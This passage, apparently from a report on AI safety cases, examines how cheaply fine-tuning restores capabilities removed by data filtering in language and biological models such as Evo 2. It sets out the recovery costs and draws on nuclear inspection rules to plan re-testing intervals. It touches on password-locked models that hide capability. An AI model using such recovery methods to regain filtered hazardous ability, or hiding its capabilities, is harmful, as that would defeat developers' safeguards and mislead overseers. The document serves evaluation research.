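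The largest model trained with tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

The effects were much smaller in the recovery experiments, in which the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had undergone unlearning, and the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many. So a model can be extremely bad at a subject and still learn it fairly quickly. The deficit arises because the model has to pick up medicine indirectly from other subjects during pretraining, whereas an attacker supplies medical text directly.

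The figure of 1.5 is also far below the tenfold advantage that *Deep Ignorance* reports for filtering over post-training methods. The two experiments used different unlearning methods, model sizes and definitions of recovery, so their results don't contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that a filter will be ten times as durable as unlearning just because one filter was.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression to filtering. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data, up to 20 per cent of its tokens. Then, once every 50 pretraining steps, they took a step in the opposite direction to make the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. Performance in neighbouring subjects also fell somewhat, though less in biology than in medicine, and much less in general knowledge.

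| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The table shows how many million fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's predictions of medical text. At the largest model size, suppression raised this number more than 20-fold over document filtering alone.

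The method adds only a few cents to the price of restoring the capability. Fine-tuning a model with 1.03 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes about 0.013 exaFLOPs, which an H100 at 34 per cent utilisation would complete in about 40 seconds, for roughly four cents. After document filtering alone, recovery would cost about a fifth of a cent. Glarou and Jaggi describe the budgets as small in absolute terms and do not claim that the method would stop an attacker. They show that training choices can raise recovery cost by a large factor, and that the factor grew with model size over the range they tested.

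Glarou and Jaggi's four-cent figure may also understate the cost of restoring useful medical ability. For the two largest models, they continued the attack well after the models could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. When they stopped, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than models with document filtering alone. It is evidently easier to match the unfiltered model at predicting medical text than at performing medical tasks.

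Another of their experiments compared two ways of setting up the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters and keeps running averages from one step to the next. When ordinary training and suppression shared those averages, the finished model looked far worse at medicine than when each had separate averages. Nearly all of the extra deficit vanished in the first few steps of fine-tuning. A developer who compared the two models without fine-tuning them would have wrongly judged the one trained with shared averages to be safer.

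### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The clearest case of an inability losing credit is Evo 2, an open-weight model that reads and generates DNA sequences. Its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. They reported that the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect these viruses. This result served as evidence that the exclusion had worked, so the inability was both designed and supported by a test.

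Wei, Che and colleagues tested that inability in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (October 2025), using a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on sequences from some viruses and measured how well it predicted sequences from viruses they had held back. When they held back a single species and trained on its close relatives, the model needed only 50 steps to predict the missing species as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. That took 0.72 hours on an H100, or about $3 at the price Maiwald and colleagues use.

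Recovery was much harder across larger evolutionary distances. Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus (a group of related species) and trained the model on the rest of its family (a group of related genera). In one family, 1,000 training steps improved the model's predictions by about 20 per cent, but they were still worse than its predictions for harmless sequences. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Holding back a whole genus may therefore protect a good deal more than holding back one species, which protects very little if the species' relatives are public.

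They also repeated the kind of test used to support the original claim. A score of 1 means the model ranks mutations by their effect exactly as laboratory experiments do, and 0 means no relation. Evo 2 scored 0.034 before fine-tuning and 0.164 after 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 hours on an H100 and would cost about $116. The higher score is close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

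Wei and colleagues then looked for the capability without fine-tuning Evo 2. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the effects of mutations from Evo 2's internal activity. It scored as high as 0.159, and they conclude that the knowledge was already present despite the filter. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because Evo 2's score was only 53 per cent higher than that of a general language model that had never trained on genetic sequences and was tested in the same way. The probe presumably learned a lot from its own 5,600 labelled examples. Some relevant knowledge probably did survive in Evo 2, but less than the score of 0.159 suggests.

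A larger gap in the evidence was that nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. ESM-2 is a different kind of model with different training data, so Evo 2 could catch up with it without recovering what the filter removed. Another 2025 experiment, by Black and colleagues, had the same limitation. According to Maiwald and colleagues, it showed that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes improves some of its dual-use capabilities, but it didn't show how good the model would have been without the filter.

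### A filtered model with an unfiltered twin

Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison, though for protein models, not Evo 2. They trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each with and without data filtering. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, while the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

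Filtering viral proteins out of the training data worked, and it worked better in larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score for predicting mutation effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but only 0.071 in filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved by the same amount. So the filter specifically reduced the models' ability to make predictions about viral proteins, and nobody could have established that for Evo 2.

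Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost capability at every model size. When Maiwald and colleagues then trained the recovered and unfiltered models further on laboratory measurements, the two models' scores stayed almost identical.

The headline range of $47 to $79 is for the most expensive case. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict mutation effects took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $16 to $23. The 650-million-parameter model was slowest to recover this ability for a group made up of viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses. Proteins from pathogens on government control lists took less than half as much computation. A safety case that quoted only the highest figure would therefore overstate the protection for the pathogens that matter most.

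Maiwald and colleagues restored part of the lost ability without using any of the removed data. They trained the filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This raised its score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of tests, it closed 33 per cent of the gap. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on unrelated text restored nothing. This may be because the effects of mutations follow general rules that hold across proteins, whereas an exam question usually requires a particular fact. If so, filtering should be better at preventing a model from recalling facts than from learning general skills.

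The table puts all results on a common scale by pricing computation at $4 per H100-hour. For studies that reported tokens, we used the formula above to calculate the number of operations.

| Source and model | What counted as recovery | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | End of the longest attack on biothreat questions | about 10 | about $42 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion, suppression | Predicting medical text as well as the unfiltered model | about 0.01 | about 4 cents |
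| Wei and colleagues, 7 billion | Predicting an unseen virus from its close relatives | 0.72 | about $3 |
| Wei and colleagues, 7 billion | Approaching another model's score on mutation effects | 28.9 | about $116 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Matching the unfiltered model on mutation effects | about 4 to 6 | about $16 to $23 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Predicting viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model | 12 to 20 | $47 to $79 |

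None of these prices includes data, labour or failed attempts. The rows also measure different things, so they can't rank the methods.

Evo 2's low score on mutation effects had supported a claim about what users could do with the open-weight model. After October 2025, it supported only a much weaker claim about the model as released. The protein study also makes it hard to defend the more general assumption that filtering protects a biological model when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They find some encouragement for controlling the data in their results, because the models learned little about a viral family unless they had trained on it.

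### Whether larger models cost more to restore

All of these models are small compared with leading AI systems, so the value of filtering depends heavily on how the training needed to recover a capability changes with model size. The available results conflict. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover. Maiwald and colleagues report the opposite for proteins, where larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens.

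Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of denominator. The language-model researchers gave larger models more training text, about 20 tokens per parameter in Glarou and Jaggi's case, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. If every model needed the same number of tokens to recover, that number as a share of training tokens would fall with model size in the first design and stay constant in the second, even though the attacker's task was the same in both.

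Comparing absolute numbers of tokens avoids that problem, but the results still disagree. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with document filtering, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell from 0.13 million to 0.10 million as models grew, but it rose with size in the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens because they learn faster from each one. But the filter also left larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and this wider gap outweighed the faster learning.

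The protein trend is less certain for the largest models than it looks. The model with 650 million parameters needed 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, and the one with 3 billion needed 14 to 24. But the larger model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token, so its 14 to 24 exaFLOPs process as many tokens as 3.4 to 5.9 would in the smaller model. That range includes 4.1 to 4.6, so the larger model may have needed more tokens, fewer, or the same number. The range is so wide because Maiwald and colleagues scored the larger model at only four points during fine-tuning.

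The attacks also differed in how the learning rate was chosen. For each language model, the researchers searched for the rate that restored performance with the least fine-tuning, while Maiwald and colleagues used one rate for protein models of every size. A determined attacker would tune the settings, so the protein figures may overstate how much fine-tuning is needed, and the error could be larger at some model sizes than at others.

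Maiwald and colleagues suggest that recovery cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. A rough extrapolation makes that doubtful if computation is the only obstacle. If a model with 300 billion parameters needed no more tokens than the one with 3 billion, its recovery would cost 100 times as much, between $4,700 and $7,900. That might deter a hobbyist but hardly an organised group. For computation alone to deter such a group, the number of tokens would also have to keep growing, as it did with suppression in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, whose largest model had 1.03 billion parameters.

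The trend could also reverse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility of U-shaped scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective as models grow and then less so. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful of documents a user supplies. The experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they can't rule this out, and a developer of a much larger model would have to measure directly how hard the filtered skill is to restore.

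### How far the proxies reach

The researchers in these studies measured how well models predict medical text or viral proteins, answer exam questions, or rank mutations. None of them restored a dangerous capability and then measured the danger. Maiwald and colleagues state that their tests measure capability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this kind. Wei and colleagues likewise say their findings don't show a real-world threat. Even after fine-tuning, mutation rankings were far from reliable, with a score of 0.164.

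The proxies also don't always improve together. Fine-tuning made Evo 2 much better at predicting sequences from one virus within 100 steps, but hardly changed how well a probe could estimate the virulence of that virus's strains. Wei and colleagues infer that success at predicting sequences may be a poor guide to that kind of knowledge. Recovery would look nearly complete if measured only by sequence prediction, but almost absent if measured only by the probe.

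Fine-tuning can raise a model's score without teaching it anything true. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false information about biological threats, hoping to make real knowledge harder to restore. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these false documents often raised their scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Some of the apparent recovery after fine-tuning on genuine material may have the same cause, in which case restoring the real knowledge would take more training than measured.

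Averages also obscure differences between viruses. In the largest protein model, one virus family accounted for about three-quarters of the damage filtering did to viral protein prediction. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the filter had made the model worse at predicting the effects of mutations. For many other viruses, the filter may have removed very little, so easy recovery may show only that there was little to recover.

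These limits affect the developer's case as much as the critic's. A cheap recovery on a proxy doesn't prove that a model has become dangerous, so a $79 recovery on protein models isn't grounds for announcing a new biological threat. But the original claim of inability usually rests on a proxy too. Evo 2's developers had pointed to a low score for predicting the effects of mutations, and Wei and colleagues raised that score nearly fivefold with 29 hours of computing. A developer who accepted the low score as evidence of safety can't consistently dismiss the higher one for being a proxy.

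## How nuclear plants inspect what their safety cases rely on

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor, it accepts claims about steel and concrete that will stay in service for decades. A weld that passed every examination before start-up can later crack from heat, stress or corrosion. Operators therefore have to re-examine components throughout the plant's life, and a good result counts only until the next examination is due.

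Many safety systems in a nuclear plant have a backup, but the NRC points out that no redundant system would keep the core cooled if the reactor vessel, the steel container around the core, failed. Neutrons from the core also change the steel's toughness, its resistance to cracking. A safety case that relies solely on an AI model's inability is similarly vulnerable to a change in one property.

### Inspecting welds and pipes

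The main inspection rule is section 50.55a of the federal nuclear regulations (eCFR, *Codes and standards*, as of July 2026). It relies on a code written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Section XI of that code covers in-service inspection, the scheduled examination of components during a plant's operating life. The code's provisions bind operators once the NRC adopts them into its regulations, according to NRC's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026). The NRC can attach conditions to provisions it considers too weak and waive those it considers needlessly strict.

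The NRC requires operators who use recent editions of the code to examine the full length of every tube in a new steam generator before start-up. This baseline helps later inspectors distinguish a growing crack from an imperfection that was always there.

After start-up, operators examine many components by sampling them over an inspection interval, traditionally ten years. The sample size depends partly on how quickly damage is likely to develop. Some vulnerable welds, for example, have a thin layer of more resistant metal over them. On pipes that carry hot water from the reactor, operators must examine all of these welds in every interval. On the cooler pipes that return the water, operators need to examine only a quarter of these welds and can wait up to 20 years to do so.

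Inspectors must show that they can find flaws. Those who use ultrasound must practise every year on metal that contains cracks, or on recordings from such metal. Under older editions of the code, an inspector who can reach only one side of a vessel weld must first succeed on test pieces whose flaws reflect sound poorly or resemble those in the vessel.

Operators can leave a crack in place if it meets Section XI's acceptance standards, which limit the size of a flaw relative to the thickness of the metal. If the flaw is larger, they must repair it, replace the component, or show by analysis that the flaw will remain tolerable. The result can depend on which thickness is used. Suppose a crack 1.5 millimetres deep lies within a protective layer 3 millimetres thick, on a wall 75 millimetres thick. The crack's depth is 2 per cent of the wall's thickness but half of the layer's. The NRC requires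 operators to use the layer's thickness because the layer protects the weld.

Operators continue to monitor accepted flaws. If a flaw in a repaired or protected weld grows more than the operator's earlier analysis predicted, the operator must notify the NRC promptly and send a report within 30 days of restarting the plant. The crack may still be small at that point, but its growth means the analysis was wrong.

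Inspection methods also change while the component stays the same. At set times, a plant must move to the latest edition of Section XI that the NRC has adopted. This process is slow. ASME publishes an edition every two years, but the NRC adopted the 2021 edition only in August 2024, and in February 2026 it was still proposing to adopt the 2023 edition. Plants already using the 2017 edition or a later one update after every second interval, or about every 20 years if intervals last ten years. The NRC can act faster on a particular problem. In 2024, it gave operators of pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, one year to adopt revised examination requirements for certain vulnerable welds.

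### When one flaw enlarges the sample

A crack in one component may have a cause that affects others. Alloy 600, a nickel alloy widely used in pressurised-water reactors, and its associated weld metals can crack under stress in hot water. The regulations group components that contain these metals, and a leak in one can lead to an examination of the whole group.

When a visual inspection reveals a leak, the operator must either find out where the crack is, how long it is and which way it runs, or replace the vulnerable metal in every component of the group. If the crack runs around the pipe or nozzle, and this type of cracking may have caused it, the operator must use ultrasound or another non-visual method to examine at least as many components in the group as were found leaking. If this sample contains another crack running around a component, the operator must examine the rest of the group.

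For example, if two nozzles in a group of 30 leak because of such cracks, the operator must examine at least two nozzles by non-visual methods. If that sample contains another crack of the same kind, the operator must examine the entire group. The extent of the examination therefore depends on the kind of crack as well as the number found. Direction matters because a crack that runs around a pipe can eventually sever it, while a lengthwise crack is more likely to leak first.

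The NRC applies similar reasoning to places that inspectors cannot reach. If they find damage on an accessible part of the containment (the structure that encloses the reactor), the operator must assess whether inaccessible parts could have the same damage. Plants with renewed licences must also reassess buried concrete in contact with soil or groundwater at least every five years. If workers uncover some of it for any other reason, the operator must examine that part.

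### Steel specimens that age ahead of the vessel

Ordinary inspections find existing damage, but operators also anticipate damage to the reactor vessel by exposing samples of similar steel to more neutrons than the vessel receives. CustomsMobile's *Appendix H to Part 50*, a copy of the federal text checked in August 2026, sets out the requirements for this testing. They apply unless the operator can show that no point on the vessel will receive more than 10^17 fast neutrons per square centimetre during its design life.

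Before the reactor starts, the operator places specimens in sealed capsules near the inside wall of the vessel, level with the core. The specimens' temperature and the energies of the neutrons striking them should match those at the wall as closely as practicable. EPRI's *XI.M31 (NUREG-2191 R0)* explains that the capsules typically receive more neutrons than the wall because they sit between it and the core, so operators can test the specimens before the wall has had the same exposure.

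The size of this head start is the lead factor:

L = rate of neutron exposure at the capsule / highest rate at the vessel's inner surface.

If the lead factor is 3, for example, and the reactor runs steadily, a capsule removed after 20 years has received as many neutrons as the wall will receive in 60. The operator can test its specimens to learn, 40 years in advance, how brittle the wall is likely to become.

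The NRC must approve in advance the schedule for withdrawing capsules. The standard for the schedule calls for three to five capsules, with more for steels that engineers expect neutrons to change most. After each withdrawal, a laboratory breaks notched specimens with a swinging hammer at several temperatures. Steel is brittle when cold and tough when warm, and neutrons raise the temperature at which it changes between the two. The operator has 18 months to report the results, and if they require new limits on the plant's pressure and temperature, the report must include a date for submitting those limits.

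The operator then compares the steel's predicted condition with the screening limits in section 50.61 of the regulations. These limits address an accident in which cold emergency water suddenly chills a vessel still under pressure, which could make a crack spread through brittle steel. The measure is a reference temperature that rises as the steel becomes more brittle:

reference temperature = starting value + shift caused by neutrons + allowance for uncertainty.

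The rule has long set the limit at 270°F for plates, forgings and lengthwise welds, and at 300°F for welds that run around the vessel. Without enough results from specimens, engineers estimate the shift as

shift = C × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log₁₀ f),

where C depends on the steel's copper and nickel content, and f is the neutron exposure in units of 10^19 per square centimetre. With C at 100°F and f at 3, the predicted shift is about 129°F. Suppose that is the exposure the wall will reach after 60 years, but specimens removed after 20 years show a shift of 160°F. The other values in the table are also invented, and the allowance stays the same for simplicity.

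| Plate after 60 years | Predicted (°F) | Using specimen results (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 20 | 20 |
| Shift caused by neutrons | 129 | 160 |
| Allowance for uncertainty | 56 | 56 |
| Reference temperature | 205 | 236 |
| Distance below the 270°F limit | 65 | 34 |

The vessel still passes, but its margin has almost halved. Like the elicitation margin defined earlier, this margin is a limit minus the worst value that current evidence supports.

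Appendix G, another part of the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets a vessel operate only while it meets the toughness requirements, taking the specimen results into account. An operator whose vessel approaches the limits can rearrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons reach the wall. NRC (1995) added rules for another option, thermal annealing, which heats the vessel to reverse some of the embrittlement.

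The longer a plant will run, the more exposure its specimens need. The original withdrawal schedules assumed a 40-year licence, and EPRI notes that plants running longer may need spare capsules or specimens rebuilt from old ones. A specimen with a lead factor of 3 is exposed three times as fast as the wall, so it takes about 27 years to receive the exposure that the wall will receive in 80.

Operators may also share specimens between reactors, if the NRC agrees. The reactors must be similar enough for an accurate comparison of radiation damage, and the operators must measure neutron exposure at each reactor and exchange their data. They also need a plan in case the reactor holding the specimens shuts down for a long time.

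### Revisions to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The inspection provisions described above were in force in the July 2026 text of section 50.55a, which the NRC had last amended in January. That text also incorporates a July 2025 guide to alternatives that operators may use without conditions. The NRC last amended Appendix H in 2023. An earlier revision had already reduced the testing by making uninformative types of specimen optional. Hanson explained in *Response Sheet* that results gathered since 1973 justified the change.

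Larger changes may follow. In July, the NRC proposed revising its rules for almost every stage of a plant's life (NRC, 2026). Operators could ask for alternatives to more of the requirements in section 50.55a, and licence renewals would last 40 years instead of 20, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). None of the 17 provisions summarised in that article concerns specimen capsules or the screening limits. The NRC aimed to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal was evidently still pending in October, when the NRC issued a narrower rule on data from demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes the narrower rule as the first major reactor rule completed under the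 same presidential order.

### An analogy with AI testing

The NRC wrote none of these rules with AI in mind, so they apply here only by analogy. The most useful idea to borrow is probably the head start. A developer can give its testers advantages that attackers do not yet have, such as a version of the model without safeguards, a larger token budget or good fine-tuning data. If the model still fails, the developer has some evidence about what less well-equipped people will achieve later.

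One can calculate something like a lead factor for computation. Suppose testers spend eight times as much on each attempt as an attacker can afford, and the price of tokens halves every year. The attacker could then afford as many tokens per attempt in three years. In the AISI illustration discussed earlier, eight times the tokens would add about 16 points to a model's success rate. A developer could subtract those points from the elicitation margin now, before attackers can afford the extra tokens.

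The advantages given to testers have to be realistic, just as a capsule has to reproduce the conditions at the vessel wall. Testers who fine-tune a filtered model on the removed material learn how hard it is to restore the capability, but not whether someone with only a prompt could obtain it, because the training may have created the capability.

Sample enlargement would mean testing related capabilities and sister models after a claim of inability fails. The nuclear rules suggest choosing those that share the cause of the failure. If a filter missed hazardous documents because its keyword list was poor, the developer should test other subjects filtered with that list, and other models trained on the same data. If a new scaffold raises a model's score, the developer should test every model that received credit based on tests without that scaffold, even if the models have little else in common.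 In both cases, the developer needs to diagnose the failure before deciding how far to extend the tests.

Developers could also adopt the nuclear industry's practice of testing inspectors on known flaws. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models are test pieces of this kind, since the researchers knew how much capability they had hidden. If a team can't recover a capability hidden by a simple lock, its report that another model lacks a capability deserves little trust. A team that succeeds could still miss a real hidden capability, which may be harder to find. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty, which is a reason to use test pieces with flaws that are hard to detect.

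### Ageing and adversarial discovery

The analogy is weakest where it depends on ageing. Engineers can measure how many neutrons have struck a vessel and predict roughly how much the next ten years will add. In the formula above, tripling the exposure from 1 to 3 units increases the shift by only 29 per cent. Progress in elicitation has no comparable measure. Tokens and money capture part of it, but a new method can matter more than a larger budget.

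In the Naptime experiments, repeated attempts alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's buffer-overflow score only modestly, while tools and room to reason raised it far more in a single attempt. Testers who relied on more attempts for their head start might have concluded from the first result that they had a comfortable margin, with little warning of how much a better method would raise the score.

Weld inspection also differs from model testing because nobody is searching for the welds that inspectors left out. If four of 20 welds are cracked and an inspector picks five at random, the chance of missing all four cracked welds is about 28 per cent. That may be tolerable if a missed crack grows slowly and another inspection will follow. But people trying to misuse a model can concentrate on whatever the developer didn't test, and one overlooked weakness may be enough for them. A sampling method that works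 for welds can therefore be misleading for a model.

Damage to one reactor vessel doesn't spread to vessels in other plants, but a newly published elicitation method can work on every copy of a model on the same day, and perhaps on other models too. A developer that spaces its tests according to past progress could therefore lose its whole margin between two tests.

Nuclear engineers have also been surprised by Alloy 600, which they chose partly because it resisted corrosion, and whose cracking became a serious problem only in service. The regulations require plants to diagnose each leak and then check other components that share the vulnerable metal. This response transfers to AI better than the surveillance capsules do, because it doesn't require anyone to predict when the next crack will appear. Testers with a head start can still show what cheaper computation will make possible, but a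 developer can't use their results to calculate how many years an inability will last.

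## Re-testing a credited inability at intervals

Neutron exposure guides the testing of surveillance specimens in reactors, but AI developers have no comparable measure. They can find out whether an old model still lacks a capability only by retesting it with newer methods. They have to start preparing for the retest on the day they first take credit for the inability, because some of what the retest requires is hard to reconstruct later.

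### What to keep and what to compare

The developer should archive the model's original weights, the software that runs them, the original scaffold and scoring code, and a version of the model trained not to refuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this version a helpful-only model and explains that it may still underperform because it retains some aversion to harmful tasks or imitates human-level performance instead of doing its best. Including a few dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training should remove the general aversion. The original weights are worth keeping because the training that removed the refusals may also have damaged a skill.

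At every re-test, the developer runs the same private anchor tasks, along with tasks written since the last round. Anchor tasks allow comparison over time, but their answers can leak. A model whose training data ends in 2025 can still find a solution posted in 2026 if it has a search tool. People who build scaffolds may also tune them to familiar tasks.

Good fresh tasks take a long time to write. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and that OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. Such a test can no longer measure how far the newest models might go, but it could still serve as an anchor for an older model, since testers now know that an AI system can solve it.

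The developer then applies the best current elicitation methods, including any tools that users could attach, and makes four comparisons.

| What the developer compares | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|
| Old method on anchor tasks, now and at the last test | A fault in the set-up, such as altered software or scoring |
| Old and new methods on anchor tasks | Progress in elicitation |
| Anchor and fresh tasks, with the new method | Leaked answers, a scaffold tuned to familiar tasks, or tasks of unequal difficulty |
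| Filtered model and unfiltered sister, with the new method | What the filter still removes |

An unfiltered sister, a model the developer trained in the same way but without the filter, helps to interpret the other comparisons. If both models do worse on the fresh tasks by the same amount, those tasks are probably harder. If only the filtered model does worse, it may have been finding leaked answers to the anchor tasks. If the sister fails everything, the test can't reveal the capability even where it should exist, so the filtered model's failure is very weak evidence of inability.

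In the earlier example, a new method raises the filtered model's score from 20 to 35. If its sister scored 60 at the first test and now scores 75, the gap is still 40 points, so the method has helped both models equally. If the sister now scores only 62, the gap has shrunk to 27 points, and the method may be supplying what the filter took out. This distinction helps the developer decide which other models to re-test. The comparison is unreliable when the sister is already close to a perfect score, because it has little room to improve and the gap will shrink anyway.

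A developer that keeps an unfiltered sister model has to guard something more dangerous than the model it sells. Some developers will never have trained one, as with Evo 2. They could train a smaller pair, one filtered and one unfiltered, but experiments on the effort needed to recover a filtered-out capability give conflicting evidence on how such results change with model size.

### A changing deployment as a series of fixed ones

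A red team can stand in for a particular group of attackers. In the Redwood Research essay, Clymer gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. But over a long deployment, the discoveries of everyone working on machine learning will reach the attackers, and no red team can stand in for all of those people.

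Clymer proposes treating the deployment as fixed for a limited period. The developer describes conditions at least as dangerous as the present ones, tests the model under them, and relies on the result until the next test. The red team doesn't have to match the whole research community, because it can read the same published work as the attackers it represents. At each re-test, it starts with access to any work published since the last one.

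Re-testing at intervals works only if the developer writes down the conditions it is holding fixed: who can use the model, how much computation they can use, which tools they can attach, and whether they can fine-tune it. If any of these changes, the re-test is due early. For example, if the developer adds web search to a filtered model in the second month, the first month's result no longer describes the product, even if elicitation methods haven't improved.

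The approximation also depends on security. Redwood Research says the developer can notice and respond to a dangerous improvement only while the software stays secure on its servers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that testers would lose their head start over attackers if the weights leaked. The developer could still re-test its own copy and warn people, but it couldn't withdraw the stolen one.

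Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who think determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. A developer whose safety case covers such attackers should therefore assume from the start that they can fine-tune the model freely.

### How long a developer can wait

The margin has to last until the developer has finished the next test and acted on the result. To convert the margin into months, the developer needs a measure of elicitation progress, such as the compute-equivalent gain described earlier. If the inability claim would fail once new methods improved the model as much as an eightfold increase in training compute would, the margin is three doublings (2³ = 8).

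Let m be the margin in doublings at the last test, g the number of doublings that new methods add each month, and r the months needed to test the model and act on the result. After t months, new methods have used up g × t doublings, so the margin runs out after m/g months. A re-test that starts in month t leads to action in month t + r, which must come no later than m/g. Therefore

longest safe interval = m/g − r.

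In a hypothetical case, the margin m is 3 doublings, new methods add one doubling every four months, and testing and acting take three months. The margin lasts 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12 months, so the developer must start the re-test within nine months.

Nine months is the longest the developer can wait before re-testing, but it is a poor routine interval. If progress has gone exactly as expected, a re-test at that point will show 0.75 doublings left. The formula then gives a further wait of 0.75 ÷ 0.25 − 3 = 0 months, so the developer has to withdraw credit or add safeguards immediately.

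Testing earlier also shows whether the assumed rate was right. If new methods actually add a doubling every two months, a re-test in month three would find 1.5 doublings left, half the original margin. Under the formula, the developer would then have to act immediately, and the action would take effect in month six, just as the margin ran out. If the developer waited until month nine to re-test, the action would take effect in month 12, six months too late.

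The rate g should describe one unchanging model. Performance trends across the best available models can't be used directly as g because they reflect better models as well as better methods. A developer can estimate g by testing an archived model with the best elicitation methods from several past dates. The estimate will be rough, so it is safer to use the fastest plausible rate and the smallest plausible margin.

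No choice of rate accounts for a sudden jump in scores. Barnett and Thiergart note that scores often rise steadily when people keep testing the same model, which suits the formula, but they give the Naptime scaffold as a counterexample because it abruptly raised GPT-4 Turbo's buffer-overflow score. They also warn that a better elicitation method could improve a dangerous capability and its supposed warning signs at once. If a jump exceeds the remaining margin, the claim becomes false immediately, even if the developer's next test is not yet due.

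More frequent testing then limits only how long the developer relies on a false claim. If the jump is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, the next test begins half an interval later on average, and the developer then needs r months to respond. With tests every nine months and a three-month response, the developer relies on the false claim for 7.5 months on average and 12 at worst. Testing every three months reduces the average to 4.5. Responding a month faster shortens the average by a month, twice as much as cutting a month from the interval. Developers who want protection against jumps should therefore shorten their response time as well as test more often. They can also start a test as soon as a promising technique appears.

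### The intervals Anthropic first adopted

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. It set the test thresholds below the level of real concern, with a buffer intended to cover a sixfold increase. The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue during the tests. Anthropic said it needed a buffer because developers train models in discrete sizes, and because serious tests take a long time and probably require fine-tuning.

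A fourfold increase is two doublings and a sixfold increase is about 2.6, which left roughly 0.6 of a doubling for testing and responding. If effective compute had doubled every four months (again an invented rate), this margin would have been a little over two months.

Those figures applied to models still in training. The policy had a separate rule for improvements made after training, under which Anthropic would test every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. This rule is closer to the problem of a model that does not itself change. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the practice more narrowly, as re-testing the company's most capable model every three months.

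In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, a full assessment would now be due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after training, and the company would "routinely" check whether either threshold had been reached. The critic thought this was weaker than the original policy and wanted a firm promise of a full assessment at least every six months.

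A longer interval gives testers time to do each round properly, but whether six months is safe depends on the margin. At the rate and response time in the invented example, a model with a margof three doublings could wait nine months, while one with a margin of two could wait only five. An Anthropic employee made a similar argument in reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, conceding that the company's tests had significantly under-elicited its models but holding that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That defence is reasonable if someone has measured how far below the thresholds the models were. Both versions of the policy have since been superseded, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and developers' present duties are a separate matter.

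### What a run of failures can establish

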